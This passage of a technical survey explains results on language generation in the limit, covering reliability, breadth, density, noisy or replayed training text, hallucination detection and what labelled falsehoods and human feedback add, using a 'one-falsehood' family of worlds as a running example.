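|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | W0 | W0 | s2 |
| 2 | s2 | W0, W1 | W0 | s3 (false) |
| 3 | s4 | W0 to W2 | W0 | s3 (false) |
| 4 | s5 | W0 to W3 | W3 | s6 |
| 5 | s6 | W0 to W4 | W3 | s7 |

The algorithm produces the false statement twice because it has not yet reached W3 on the list. From step 4 on, it avoids s3 and is always right. If the actual world were W0, s3 would eventually appear, and the algorithm would then avoid the next missing statement instead. This would repeat forever without a mistake, because W0 contains no false statements.

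A learner that calls the first missing statement false fails in W0, as we saw. The generator only leaves that statement out, which is not an error even if the statement is true. It never determines whether it is in W0 or in one of the others.

The family is an easy test for a generator that never repeats itself. No world contains more than one falsehood, so such a generator would make at most one mistake, whatever rule it followed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm also works without repeating itself, even for families in which most statements are false, such as the bus timetables.

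### How long until the last mistake

The theorem puts no limit on how long the algorithm may take to stop producing false statements. Suppose the actual world is W7, where s7 is false, and the adversary withholds s1 while presenting s2 to s6 and then s8, s9 and so on. The algorithm avoids s1, the first missing statement, and produces s7 instead. It keeps doing this until s1 appears, which may take a billion steps.

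In *GenLimitLib*, Shuangping Li and Peng Zhang (2026) present a library of computer-checked results from 30 papers in this field, including Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem. Their definitions distinguish three guarantees by what can affect the wait before every output is new and true. In generation in the limit, the wait may depend on the actual world and on the order of the text. In *non-uniform* generation, it may depend only on the world, so for each world there is a number of different examples that is enough in any order. In *uniform* generation, the same number must be enough for every world in the family.

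Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that every countable family has a non-uniform generator. For the one-falsehood family, the generator can read d different statements and then produce the first unseen statement beyond sd. In W7, every statement it produces is true once it has read seven different statements, whichever they are. But someone who doesn't know that the world is W7 can't tell that seven is enough. No number is enough for the whole family, because the next statement produced could always be the false one.

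*No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) shows that, for any number T, an adversary can make all of the generator's first T statements false, even in a family of worlds to which the theorem applies. The paper's example is the family of all worlds in which only finitely many statements are false. The theorem applies because this family is countable. The adversary presents only statements that the generator has not produced, so everything presented so far is consistent with the world in which the generator's statements are all false and everything else is true.

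Finite families do have a uniform bound on the number of examples needed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan let m be the largest number of truths shared by any group of worlds that has only finitely many in common. After m + 1 different examples, the worlds that still fit share at least m + 1 truths, so they share infinitely many. The generator can then produce these shared truths forever without reading anything more. In some families it needs no examples at all. For instance, if either all statements are true or only those of even length are, it can produce only statements of even length from the start.

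The bound on the number of examples can be enormous. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient number of examples for every pair of infinite context-free languages, even though a sufficient number always exists. The proof converts any program into two grammars whose languages have exactly 2^t strings in common if the program halts after t steps. Anyone who could compute a sufficient number of examples could therefore solve the halting problem.

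For regular languages, the number of examples needed is computable, but it can grow as a double exponential in the number of candidates. Four languages can require more than 2^10,000 examples, even if each is recognised by a machine with at most 20k states, where k is a fixed constant. The number is still exponential for simpler classes, including the pattern languages, which Angluin had shown to be identifiable.

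These figures measure the worst-case time until the last possible mistake, not the number of mistakes. Suppose two worlds share 2^1,000 truths and the text presents only those. A generator with enough computing power can keep producing new shared truths, and it has to guess only if the text presents every one of them. Li and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold that gives a logarithmic bound on the number of mistakes for finite families. So a generator may make few mistakes even if it takes impossibly long to reach the point where it is guaranteed to make no more.

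### When someone else chooses the subject

The generators described so far can keep to whatever subject is safe, but a language model's user chooses the subject by writing a prompt. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their game so that at each step the adversary also supplies the beginning of a statement, and the generator must complete it so that the whole statement is new and true.

The theorem still holds if every prompt is *robust*, meaning that it has arbitrarily long true completions in each world on the list. The algorithm chooses a world as before and searches further, until it finds a new truth that starts with the prompt. It can succeed even if no statement in the text has started that way. The result also holds under the weaker condition that the prompt has at least one new true completion in the actual world, but the algorithm must then be able to tell whether a world on the list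 contains any suitable completion. A program can do this for context-free languages, but in general the algorithm would need extra computing power.

Prompts remove the uniform bound for finite families, however. Suppose there are two worlds, and every statement that begins with "a" is true in both. Statements that begin with "b" are true in one world if their length is odd and in the other if it is even. Without prompts, a generator can always produce true statements that begin with "a". With prompts, the adversary can present any number of "a" statements and then ask for one that begins with "b", when nothing presented so far shows which of those are true. The generator still succeeds in the limit, because the text must eventually include a statement that begins with "b", and its length identifies the world.

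### Generating without memory

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm stores every example it has seen. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* examines a generator with no memory, not even a count of past examples, so its output depends only on the current one. If the text may repeat a statement infinitely often, an adversary can turn a single mistake into infinitely many. But if each statement appears only finitely often, and the generator may output an infinite set of statements instead of a single one, every countable family is still generable.

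When this generator reads statement number x, it takes the first x worlds on the list, keeps those in which the statement is true, and outputs every statement true in all of them. If there are only finitely many such statements, it instead uses the longest shorter initial part of the list that gives infinitely many. In the one-falsehood family, when it reads s100, it takes W0 to W99. It keeps them all, because s100 is true in each, and outputs s100 and every later statement, since these are the statements they share. If the actual world is W7, only the outputs for s1 to s6 contain the false statement. Each of these six statements appears finitely often, so the generator eventually stops making mistakes.

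The generator needs to answer with a set because it cannot remember which statements it has already seen. If it answered each example with a single statement, the adversary could present that statement just before the example, so the answer would not be new.

### Falsehoods in the text

A finite number of false statements in the text does not change which countable families are generable, even if the generator doesn't know how many there are. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) attributes this result to earlier work by Raman and Raman. It holds because the list of worlds can be extended to include every version of each world in which finitely many more statements count as true. The longer list is still countable, and one of its entries is K together with the false statements in the text. On this list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually produces only new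 statements from that entry. Once the false statements have all appeared in the text, they are no longer new, so these new statements are all true.

This depends on the rule that a generator may not repeat the text. Suppose the actual world is W7, and s7 appears in the text by mistake. The text now lists every statement, exactly as a text for W0 would, so no one could tell from the text that s7 is false. The generator succeeds only because the rule bars it from producing s7 once s7 has appeared. A language model is free to repeat what it has read, so this result does not guarantee that it will avoid repeating false statements.

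Aaron Li and Ian Zhang (2026) report in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* that, when the text contains infinitely many falsehoods, all countable families remain generable if and only if the share of false statements tends to zero. A corpus in which a steady 1% of statements are false does not meet this condition, although some families may still be generable from it.

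Li and Zhang study families that may be uncountable, and bound the number of examples a generator needs before it produces only new true statements. In their example, statements are arranged in endless columns, and in each world every column is either entirely true or entirely false, with at least one true. If the text is clean, one example is enough, since the rest of its column must be true. If one statement in the text may be false, the adversary can present one statement from each of many columns, and the generator cannot rely on any particular column. It can wait for two statements from the same column, which must both be true, but no bound on the number of examples is possible, even one that depends on the world. Li and Zhang also prove that if a family has a uniform generator (one bound for all worlds) or a non-uniform generator (a bound for each world) that tolerates one false statement,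 it has one for any fixed finite number of false statements. This does not hold for generation in the limit, which requires no bound. For every number i, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang found a family that is generable in the limit with i false statements in the text but not with i + 1.

### The generator's own statements in the text

Developers now train language models partly on text produced by earlier models. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a game in which each example is either true or something the generator produced earlier. The examples may include infinitely many falsehoods, but only ones that the generator introduced.

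Every countable family remains generable in the limit. Racca and colleagues' algorithm, Witness Protection, treats an example as certain only if it has not produced that statement itself. It also avoids producing statements that could later distinguish between candidate worlds. In the one-falsehood family, s3 would rule out W3 if it appeared in the text. But if the generator had already produced s3, its appearance could be an echo of that output and would not rule out W3. So the algorithm does not produce s3 while it is still considering W3.

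Replay can make it impossible to guarantee how many different examples a generator needs before it is always right. Racca and colleagues show this with a family of sets of whole numbers. In world P, the truths are all the positive numbers. In world Pn, they are 1 to n together with zero and all the negative numbers. Suppose a generator is guaranteed to be right in P after d different examples. The adversary presents 1 to d and then repeats whatever the generator outputs. To be right in P, the generator must keep producing new positive numbers. But the same text is possible in Pd, where all those new numbers are false and appear only because the adversary repeated them. A guarantee for Pd would require the generator to switch at some point to truths of Pd, which would break its guarantee for P. Generation in the limit avoids this problem because a text for Pd must eventually contain zero.

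Replay does not make uniform generation harder. The generator repeats its first example until it has read enough different ones, so in the meantime it produces no false statements that could be replayed to it. But some uncountable families can no longer be generated in the limit if a single statement is replayed. Even some finite families fail if the generator must name a whole world at each step and the adversary may replay any statement that is true in that world.

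### Families that no list can hold

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem requires a countable family. This covers any collection of worlds that have finite descriptions, because we can list all finite descriptions. But infinitely many unrelated facts may have no finite description. Suppose each raven may or may not be black, independently of the others, and infinitely many are black. The text lists the black ravens, and the generator must name a black raven that the text has not yet listed. An adversary can avoid ever presenting a raven that the generator has named. The text is then consistent with a world in which the generator has been wrong every time.

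Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, prove that such families exist, and that for them an adversary can stop any algorithm from ever producing a truth. The difficulty would disappear if the truths of arithmetic belonged to every world and the generator could choose its subject, since it could then produce true sums and no statements about ravens.

Some families fall between these extremes, and for them a generator can make its mistakes rare but cannot stop making them. Li, Raman and Tewari give an example. In a version with ravens, the birds live in separate flocks of one, two, three and more, and each flock contains at most one bird that is not black. From step t to step 2t, a generator can name different birds from a single flock of at least 4t birds. It makes at most one mistake in that stretch, and so at most 20 in the first million steps.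 But every flock is finite, so the generator must keep moving to new flocks, and the adversary can make it wrong once in each. The number of mistakes therefore grows without bound, although their share of all outputs shrinks to zero.

Panigrahi and colleagues measure the long-run share of steps at which a generator is wrong. They prove that allowing infinitely many mistakes, with a long-run share of zero, makes more families generable than Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition does. For every error rate above zero, some family can be generated at that rate but not at any lower one. For example, there is a family for which the best possible generator is wrong 30% of the time.

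A low error rate can be misleading if the generator may repeat itself. It could keep repeating a few truths and occasionally produce a new falsehood, so that most of its different statements were false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove a second hierarchy for generators that never repeat themselves. All the families in these hierarchies are uncountable, since countable ones need only finitely many mistakes. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) shows that occasional errors can still improve breadth for countable families when the text permanently omits some truths.

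*Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (Li, Han and colleagues, September 2026) determines exactly which families are generable with finitely many mistakes, and its proof was checked by computer. A family is generable in this sense if and only if each world can be assigned a finite set of its truths, called a *witness*, such that after any finite number of examples, the worlds that fit the examples and whose witnesses have appeared in full share infinitely many truths, if there are any such worlds. Witnesses may therefore leave many worlds possible, whereas a tell-tale has to rule out every narrower world.

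For the one-falsehood family, s1 can be the witness for W0 and s(n+1) the witness for each Wn. After finitely many examples, only finitely many witnesses have appeared, and the corresponding worlds agree on all but finitely many statements. Every countable family has single-statement witnesses, but some uncountable families need larger ones, and for some no fixed size is enough. An adversary can delay a witness of any size for an arbitrarily long time, so the condition gives no bound on the wait.

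## How much of the truth a reliable generator can cover

A generator can avoid errors forever by producing only a tiny part of the truth. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical program, meant to produce English, whose only outputs are sentences describing it as good, very good, very very good and so on. Each sentence is valid and new, but together they cover almost none of the language.

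Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can end up in a similar position, because it may keep moving to narrower worlds. In an example from Cai and colleagues, every statement on a list s1, s2, s3 and so on is true in world 1. In world 2, the truths are s1, s2 and everything from s4 on. In world 3, they are s1 to s3 and everything from s8 on. In general, world i has a gap between statement i and statement 2^i. Suppose the actual world is world 1 and the text presents the statements in order. After t steps, the text has included statements from the gaps of worlds 2 to t − 1, which rules those worlds out. World t still fits, and its first truth that has not appeared is statement 2^t. The algorithm therefore produces s2, s4, s8, s16 and so on. It never makes a mistake, but it produces only 19 of the first million truths.

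Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a reliable generator must lose breadth in this way. The answer depends on whether we measure breadth by what the generator could produce if it stopped reading now, or by everything it produces over its whole history.

### Covering everything, or almost everything

For the first kind of measure, the generator outputs at each step t a set G_t of all the statements it could produce. Let S_t be the set of statements it has read. The generator has *exact breadth* if G_t = K \ S_t, so that it can produce every truth it has not read and no falsehoods. It has *approximate breadth* if G_t contains no falsehoods and leaves out only finitely many truths. In both cases, the requirement must hold at every step from some point on.

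Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that exact breadth is impossible for a large class of generators if no learner can identify the family from text. Such a generator would supply the labels that a text lacks, because from some point on a statement would be true exactly when it had appeared in the text or belonged to G_t. A learner could then guess the first world on its list that agreed with these labels on the first t statements, and would identify K after all.

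The argument requires a program that can check whether a statement belongs to G_t. No program can do this for every generator, since someone could build a generator that produces a certain statement only if some other program halts. But Kalavasis and colleagues show that such a program exists for any generator that writes one token at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each token, as language models do.

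Charikar and Pabbaraju independently found a family on which every generator fails, whether or not a program can check the generator's outputs. Their notion of breadth, *exhaustive generation*, is also less demanding, because it lets the generator produce finitely many falsehoods if the text stops and counts truths it has already read or produced as covered.

An adversary can defeat any generator in the following example. Suppose a bus runs every day, and either it started on some particular day or it has always been running. The adversary presents days 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator's set contains no day before 0, as it must if the bus started on day 0. The adversary then presents day −1, continues with later days, and waits until the set contains no day before −1. It repeats this with day −2, day −3 and so on. If one of the waits never ends, the generator's set contains falsehoods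 forever. If they all end, the text covers every day, so the bus has always been running, and the generator has left out infinitely many truths at infinitely many steps.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, extended this method to every family that fails Angluin's condition. In such a family, some world W has no tell-tale, so any finite part of W that the adversary has presented is also contained in a narrower world. The adversary continues with a text for that narrower world until the generator's set is exactly the unseen part of it. At that point, the set omits at least one truth of W. The adversary then presents the next truth of W and repeats the process with another narrower world. Conversely, a generator that can identify K can also produce everything in it. Exact breadth is therefore possible for a family if and only if the family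 meets Angluin's condition.

The proof relies only on the property that no set can have exact breadth for two different worlds. Any other goal with this property faces the same limit. For example, we might ask only that the generator's statements be false less often in the actual world than in any other world on the list. Even this is impossible in general for families that fail Angluin's condition.

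Approximate breadth lacks this property, because one set can have approximate breadth for two worlds that differ in only finitely many statements, so the condition for it is weaker. Each world W must have a finite set T of its truths such that every narrower world containing T lacks only finitely many truths of W. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for approximate breadth, and Charikar and Pabbaraju proved the same for exhaustive generation. The family of daily buses and the regular languages both fail the condition.

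### What one possible falsehood costs

The one-falsehood family fails Angluin's condition but meets the weaker one because each Wn lacks only one truth of W0. Exact breadth would require the generator to include every unseen statement when the truth is W0, and every unseen statement except sn when the truth is Wn. The adversary that withholds one statement at a time prevents this, because the generator either keeps a falsehood forever or leaves out a truth infinitely many times.

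Approximate breadth is easy to achieve. At step t, the generator's set can consist of all unseen statements after st. Once t reaches n, every statement in this set is true in Wn. The set always leaves out only finitely many truths, but the number left out can grow without limit. After a million steps, the generator can no longer produce any of the first million statements, even though at most one of them is false.

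Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can cover more of the truth if it outputs all the unseen truths of the world it has chosen. In W0, it then leaves out at most one unseen truth, the first one on the list. But it may take longer to become reliable, because an adversary can still delay it by withholding an early truth. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this version achieves exact breadth on every family that meets Angluin's condition and approximate breadth on every family that meets the weaker one. On all other countable families, it still eventually produces only truths. The algorithm does not need to be told which kind of family it is working with.

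Neither of these generators has to settle on a final set. If we require a generator to do so, approximate breadth becomes as hard as exact breadth, and both need Angluin's full condition. The one-falsehood family shows why. Suppose a generator with approximate breadth always settles on this family. Then there is a finite sequence of statements after which no further truths of W0 change its set, for the same reason that locking sequences exist. The set leaves out only finitely many statements, so it contains some sn that is not in the sequence. If an adversary presents the sequence and then the rest of Wn, the set never changes, so the false sn stays in it.

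Labelled falsehoods remove the conflict between reliability and coverage. Given an informant, which labels statements as true or false, a learner can identify K in any countable family, so a generator can produce every unseen truth. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback after pretraining could reduce hallucinations without narrowing what a model can produce.

### Half of the truths

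Approximate breadth allows the generator to miss a million truths but not infinitely many, even if those are a negligible share of the whole. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure the share instead. They assume that the truths come in a fixed order, which might reflect their importance. Let D be the set of truths that the generator produces before they appear in the text, and let K[n] be the first n truths in the order. The *lower density* of the generator's output is

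lim inf |D ∩ K[n]| / n, as n → ∞.

A lower density of 1/4, for example, means that for large n the generator produces at least about a quarter of the first n truths. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has lower density 0 in the example with the gaps.

A generator that produces one statement per step cannot guarantee producing more than half of the truths before the adversary presents them, even if it knows the truth set from the start. At each step, the adversary presents the first truth that neither side has produced yet, and the generator then produces one truth. The adversary therefore gets to at least half of the first n truths before the generator does. It must occasionally present a truth the generator has already produced, because a text must be complete, but it can do this rarely enough not to affect the bound. According to Cai and colleagues, a generator that produces q statements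 per step can reach q/(q + 1), so nine statements per step are enough for 90%.

Kleinberg and Wei first found an algorithm that guarantees a lower density of 1/8 for every countable family. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised this to 1/2, which is optimal. So a generator that doesn't know which world is actual can guarantee as large a share of the truth as one that does.

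Cai and colleagues have since found a much shorter proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified. Their algorithm changes Kleinberg and Mullainathan's in two ways:

1. It considers further worlds only after its chosen world has stayed the same for 2^τ steps, where τ counts the changes of world so far.
2. When the text contradicts the chosen world, it returns to the last broader world in its chain that still fits.

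At each step, the generator produces the first truth of the chosen world that neither it nor the text has produced. If the text's next statement also belongs to that world, it comes no earlier in the order than the generator's last output, so that output can be matched with it. The generator falls behind only when the text presents a new statement that contradicts the chosen world.

Such losses are rare. Before the algorithm moved to the narrower world, it spent 2^τ steps in the broader one, always producing the first available truth. The lost statement was available throughout, so all 2^τ outputs come before it in the order. Each loss has its own τ and set of outputs, so for w losses to occur among the first n truths, n must be at least 2 + 4 + ... + 2^w. Once the algorithm has stopped making mistakes, it can lose at most 19 of the first million truths.

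A generator that makes random choices can reach a density of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the adversary must fix the order of the text in advance. Cai and colleagues also prove that a generator can achieve the optimal density for any finite number of orders at once, which helps if people disagree about which truths matter most.

All these guarantees are for countable families. Panigrahi and colleagues construct an uncountable family on which a generator can eventually avoid all mistakes but can't guarantee a density above 0. The guarantee stays at 0 whatever rate of mistakes the generator is allowed.

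A density of 1/2 also guarantees little about what the generator can produce at a given moment. Suppose the truths of world n are s1 to sn and every statement whose number is a power of ten, and in one further world every statement is true. The adversary can present only truths of world n until the generator names a world whose truths all hold in world n, then add another statement and wait again. In the limit every statement appears, so all of them are true. Yet infinitely often the generator is limited to a world where all but finitely many of the truths are statements numbered by powers of ten.

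Kleinberg and Wei study generators that name, at each step, a world they take to contain only truths. They prove that for some families, any such generator must sometimes choose worlds that cover almost none of K, though it can return to exactly K infinitely often in between. Its output is dense only because it accumulates truths during the periods when its chosen worlds are broader.

### Texts that leave truths out

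So far, we have assumed that every truth eventually appears in the text. Kleinberg and Wei drop this assumption and let the adversary choose any infinite set C of truths, present all of C and withhold the rest forever. Generation in the limit remains possible for every countable family.

The generator can no longer rely on a single world. Suppose s7 is false in the one-falsehood family without W0, and the text contains only even-numbered statements. The learner can never find out which odd-numbered statement is false, so it cannot name a world whose truths are all in K. But it can use the statements that several worlds share. The statements true in all of W1 to Wt are those after st, and from t = 7 on, these are all true. They include odd-numbered statements, so the generator produces truths that never appear in the text.

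For an arbitrary family, the generator goes through the worlds that fit the text in order and keeps adding them to a collection as long as the worlds in it share infinitely many statements. Any world before K that lacks a statement in C eventually stops fitting. The remaining worlds before K all contain C, as does K, so together they share infinitely many statements. From some point on, the collection therefore includes K, and every statement its worlds share is true.

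If C has lower density α in K, the generator can guarantee a density of α/2. When the text contains every second truth, the guarantee is a quarter of all truths. No generator can always do better, because the family may also include a world in which only the statements in C are true. The text is then a complete text for that world, so the generator must eventually output only statements in C, and the adversary can list half of them before the generator does.

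An incomplete text limits identification much more than generation. The learner can't be expected to find K exactly, so Kleinberg and Wei ask for a set M_t with C ⊆ M_t ⊆ K from some point on. The set must include everything the text will ever present and no falsehoods. For a finite family, the statements shared by all worlds consistent with the text so far will eventually form such a set. The one-falsehood family without W0 is identifiable from complete texts, but it doesn't meet this requirement when texts can be incomplete. If the text contains only even-numbered statements, the falsehood may be odd-numbered, so every even-numbered statement may be true. The learner then faces the original problem, with W0 included.

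Kleinberg and Wei use topology to determine exactly when identification from partial texts is possible. They treat two worlds as close if they share many truths. Each finite set of W's truths defines a neighbourhood of W, which consists of all the worlds that contain that set. Angluin's condition then requires every world to have a neighbourhood that contains no narrower world, which is the standard topological property T_D. For partial texts, the same property must hold in a modified space that depends on C.

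They also show that removing one statement from the whole problem can stop a family from being identifiable from complete texts. This happens, for example, to the one-falsehood family without W0. If we delete s1 everywhere, all the remaining statements are true in W1, so W1 takes the place of W0. Removing finitely many statements cannot have this effect on identification from partial texts.

### Missing whole subjects

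A generator may cover half of the truths overall but none in some large region. Suppose a list places related statements next to each other, and a generator misses only 11 statements in a row near number 1,000, 21 near one million, 31 near one billion and so on. These gaps grow without limit, but the generator's lower density is still 1 because they make up a vanishing share of the list. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore require the generator to cover a fixed share of every sufficiently long stretch of truths. They prove that this is impossible for some countable families, where every generator that eventually stops making mistakes can be forced to leave longer and longer stretches almost empty.

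The difficulty comes from chains of narrower and narrower worlds. The adversary starts with truths of the narrowest world in a chain, and the generator has to keep to that world in case it is the actual one. When the adversary presents a truth that only the broader worlds contain, the generator can start using the other truths in the layer that the next world adds, but the adversary has already taken the first. In a stretch of 100 truths, the generator can secure 50 if all 100 come from the same layer or if two come from each of 50 layers. If one comes from each of 100 layers, it may get none.

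Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, use this count to calculate the best possible guarantee for each world in any countable family. This guarantee can take any value from 0 to 1/2, and a single generator achieves it for every world. In the one-falsehood family, no chain has more than two worlds, so the guarantee is 1/2 for every world.

This changes when statements have positions in two or more dimensions, such as subject and date. (Language models represent text as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar texts are close together.) The generator must cover every large box, including long and thin ones, and different boxes can compete for the same outputs. Kleinberg and Wei construct a family in which one generator guarantees a share of 1/4 in one particular world, and another guarantees 1/2 in every other world. But for any single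 generator, the two shares add up to at most 1/2, so its designer has to decide which possible worlds to favour.

### What users want from a truthful model

Most people who ask a model for the capital of Australia don't mind if the answer was in its training data. Density doesn't count such answers, so the ceiling of 1/2 does not limit how many questions a model could answer correctly. The guarantee of 1/2 is also less useful to these people than it sounds, because density counts everything a generator produces over an endless course of learning, while people usually consult a model whose training has finished. That training could have stopped during a period when the model's output was narrow.

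Exact and approximate breadth describe a generator at a given moment, but approximate breadth does not depend on which truths are missing. If the one-falsehood list is in order of importance, the generator that drops the first t statements loses the most important ones. Under both notions, a truth also counts as covered if the generator could produce it at all, however unlikely that is.

Users may also need a truth by a certain time. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) gives each truth a deadline that depends on its place in the order. If the deadlines grow faster than linearly with that place, a randomised generator can still produce truths on time with a density of 1/2. In exchange for timeliness, it outputs occasional falsehoods, though their share of its outputs shrinks to zero. This may suit someone who wants ideas to check, but not someone who acts on each answer.

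Local breadth comes closest to what users need, because they choose the subject and a model that covers no truths about it is useless to them. But a generator can be reliable and cover half of the truths about ravens without ever mentioning raven 7, so it may not help a user who asks whether raven 7 is black.

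## Judging whether statements are true, and what labelled falsehoods add

A learner may be asked to judge a statement it did not choose, such as "raven 7 is black". It will always be right in the limit if it calls a statement false until the statement appears in the text, and true from then on. Every true statement eventually appears and no false one does, so the learner is right about false statements from the start. This rule works for any family of worlds, and the learner doesn't need to know what the family is.

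The rule is useless to this person because it calls a statement true only after that statement has been read. In W0, where every statement is true, the rule is wrong about infinitely many statements at every step. It still succeeds in the limit because the verdict on each statement is right from some step onward, and this step need not be the same for all statements or have an upper bound.

On the one-falsehood family, a much better judge meets the same standard. It calls the first statement that has not yet appeared false, and all the others true. Its verdict on each statement ends up right in every world, and it is never wrong about more than two statements at once. In W7, for example, while s3 is missing, it wrongly rejects s3 and wrongly accepts s7. Convergence on each statement separately is too weak a standard, because it does not distinguish this judge from the worse one. Requiring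 all the verdicts to be right at once from some step on would be as hard as identification, because the verdicts would then describe the whole of K.

### Judging everything a model might output

In the judging task of Karbasi and colleagues, a detector that reads a text has to get only one verdict right in the limit, on whether G, the set of everything that a language model might output, contains a falsehood. (It can look up whether a statement belongs to G, but it cannot see the model's internal activations, which other researchers probe for signs of truth.)

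If G is finite, the detector can report that G contains a falsehood until every member of G has appeared in the text. If G is infinite, a detector following this rule would report a falsehood forever, even if all of G is true, because no finite portion of the text contains every member. Karbasi and colleagues prove that for a countable family, a detector that works for every G exists exactly when a learner can identify the family from text.

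One half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. At step t, the detector does the following:

1. It gives the text so far to the identifier and takes the world that the identifier guesses.
2. It goes through the first t entries on a list of all statements, looking for one that belongs to G but is false in the guessed world.
3. If it finds one, it reports a falsehood. Otherwise, it says that all of G is true.

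Eventually the identifier settles on K. From then on, if every statement in G is true, the detector finds nothing. If G contains falsehoods, the detector finds the first one on the list of statements at every step once t has also reached its position.

The other half turns a detector into an identifier. The learner applies the detector to each candidate world as if it were a model's output. It guesses the first world on its list that contains everything in the text so far and in which the detector reports no falsehoods. As in Angluin's procedure, the text eventually rules out every world before K that lacks a truth of K. The other worlds before K are too broad: they contain every truth of K plus some falsehoods, so the text can never rule them out. The detector eventually reports a falsehood in each of them and none in K, so the learner settles on K.

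So no general detector can learn from true statements alone if the family fails Angluin's condition. The June 2025 version of the paper wrongly illustrates this with the multiples of i, one world for each i. The greatest-common-divisor learner identifies this family, so by the paper's own theorem the family has a detector. The mistake does not affect the theorem.

The one-falsehood family is a correct example. Suppose a model might output any statement on the list, so G is the whole list and contains a falsehood in every Wn except W0. The adversary again withholds one statement at a time, but now releases it when the detector reports a falsehood. If the detector never reports one while some statement is withheld, it is wrong in the world where that statement is false. If it always reports one eventually, every statement appears, so G is entirely true and the detector has raised infinitely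 many false alarms. The same argument works when G is any infinite part of the list, such as the even-numbered statements, if the adversary withholds only members of G.

Judging can therefore be harder than generating. A generator that produces only statements beyond s1,000,000 makes no mistakes in W0 or in any of the first million other worlds, but no detector is sure to settle on the right answer about whether all the statements the generator might produce are true.

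The theorem concerns detectors that must work for every possible G, and the second half of the proof relies on that requirement. For a particular model, detection can be easy even if the family fails Angluin's condition. For example, if the truths of arithmetic belong to every world and we know that a model outputs only sums, a detector can check the sums and ignore the text.

### Do labels explain the value of human feedback?

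Karbasi and colleagues show that, given an informant, a detector exists for every countable family. The detector reports that all of G is true until the informant labels a member of G false, and from then on it reports that G contains a falsehood. It changes its verdict at most once, and its final verdict is correct because the informant will eventually label a member of G false if and only if G contains a falsehood.

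Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for expert-labelled feedback and as a reason why reinforcement learning from human feedback has been so important for making language models reliable. In this method, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to give more of the kind they prefer.

The proof gives only limited support to this conclusion. The detector ignores the family of worlds and even the statements labelled true. It catches a model only if the model might output, word for word, a statement already labelled false. Like the rule that calls every statement false until it has read that statement, the detector does not generalise to new statements. An informant makes up for this by eventually labelling every statement, but people can label only finitely many. If they label the first million statements on the one-falsehood list, a model whose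 only falsehood is s1,000,001 goes undetected.

A learner can learn more from labels if it also uses what it knows about the possible worlds. In the one-falsehood family, a single label marking s7 as false shows that every other statement is true, including the unlabelled ones. In a family where each raven may or may not be black, independently of the rest, a label on one raven reveals nothing about the others. The theorem covers both easy and hard families, so it can't show how well a model will generalise from feedback.

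The theorem also assumes that every label is correct. If one label may be wrong, s7 can be labelled true in W7, and no learner can then tell W7 from W0, just as when s7 appears in a text by mistake. If a true statement is labelled false, the detector in the proof will forever reject any model that might output it. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is still possible with noisy labels, and how many labels it needs.

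Errors in human feedback may also follow a pattern. If raters approve of whatever sounds plausible, their labels are a perfect informant for the set of plausible statements, and a learner will identify that set instead of K. Human feedback may well make models more truthful, but only if the raters are mostly right and the model generalises correctly from their ratings.

### How much negative evidence is enough

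A learner needs far fewer labelled falsehoods than an informant provides. Suppose K is at position z on the list, and the learner guesses the first world that fits the text and all the labels so far. It needs labels only to rule out earlier worlds that strictly contain K, and one well-chosen falsehood is enough for each, so it needs at most z − 1. In the one-falsehood family with W0 first on the list, it needs one labelled falsehood if K is W7 and none if K is W0.

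In their survey *Negative Data in Learning Languages*, Jain and Kinber (2007) say that the choice of falsehoods matters more than their number. They report Shinohara's result that any fixed number n of arbitrary falsehoods adds nothing to a text if every world has at least n falsehoods. This is because a learner with only a text can apply the rule "false until seen" and treat the first n statements that have not yet appeared as false. From some step on, these are the first n falsehoods, so the learner has produced its own negative examples.

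Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang proved that letting a generator ask finitely many questions about whether statements of its choice are true does not make any more families generable in the limit. A generator that can't ask questions can use the same trick as before. It answers each question "false" until the statement appears in its input, and redoes its calculations whenever an answer changes. Because there are only finitely many questions, all the answers are eventually right.

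With unlimited questions, a learner can turn a text into an informant by asking about s1, s2, s3 and so on. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang show that this makes more families generable. The added families must be uncountable, since every countable family is generable without questions. Even one question can reduce the time a learner needs. Charikar and Pabbaraju describe a family that has no uniform generator without questions but has one if the learner can ask a single question, which reveals whether the actual world belongs to an "even" or an "odd" group.

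At the other extreme, a teacher who knows K can choose falsehoods whose positions encode a program that lists K's members. Baliga, Case and Jain proved that with at most two chosen falsehoods, a learner can identify every set that has such a program. To prevent this encoding, they studied a version in which the data may contain other labelled falsehoods, so the learner can't tell which ones the teacher chose. In that version, any fixed number of chosen falsehoods is less useful than an informant, but each additional one makes more families identifiable. If the teacher may choose any finite number, depending on the world, the learner can do as much as with an informant.

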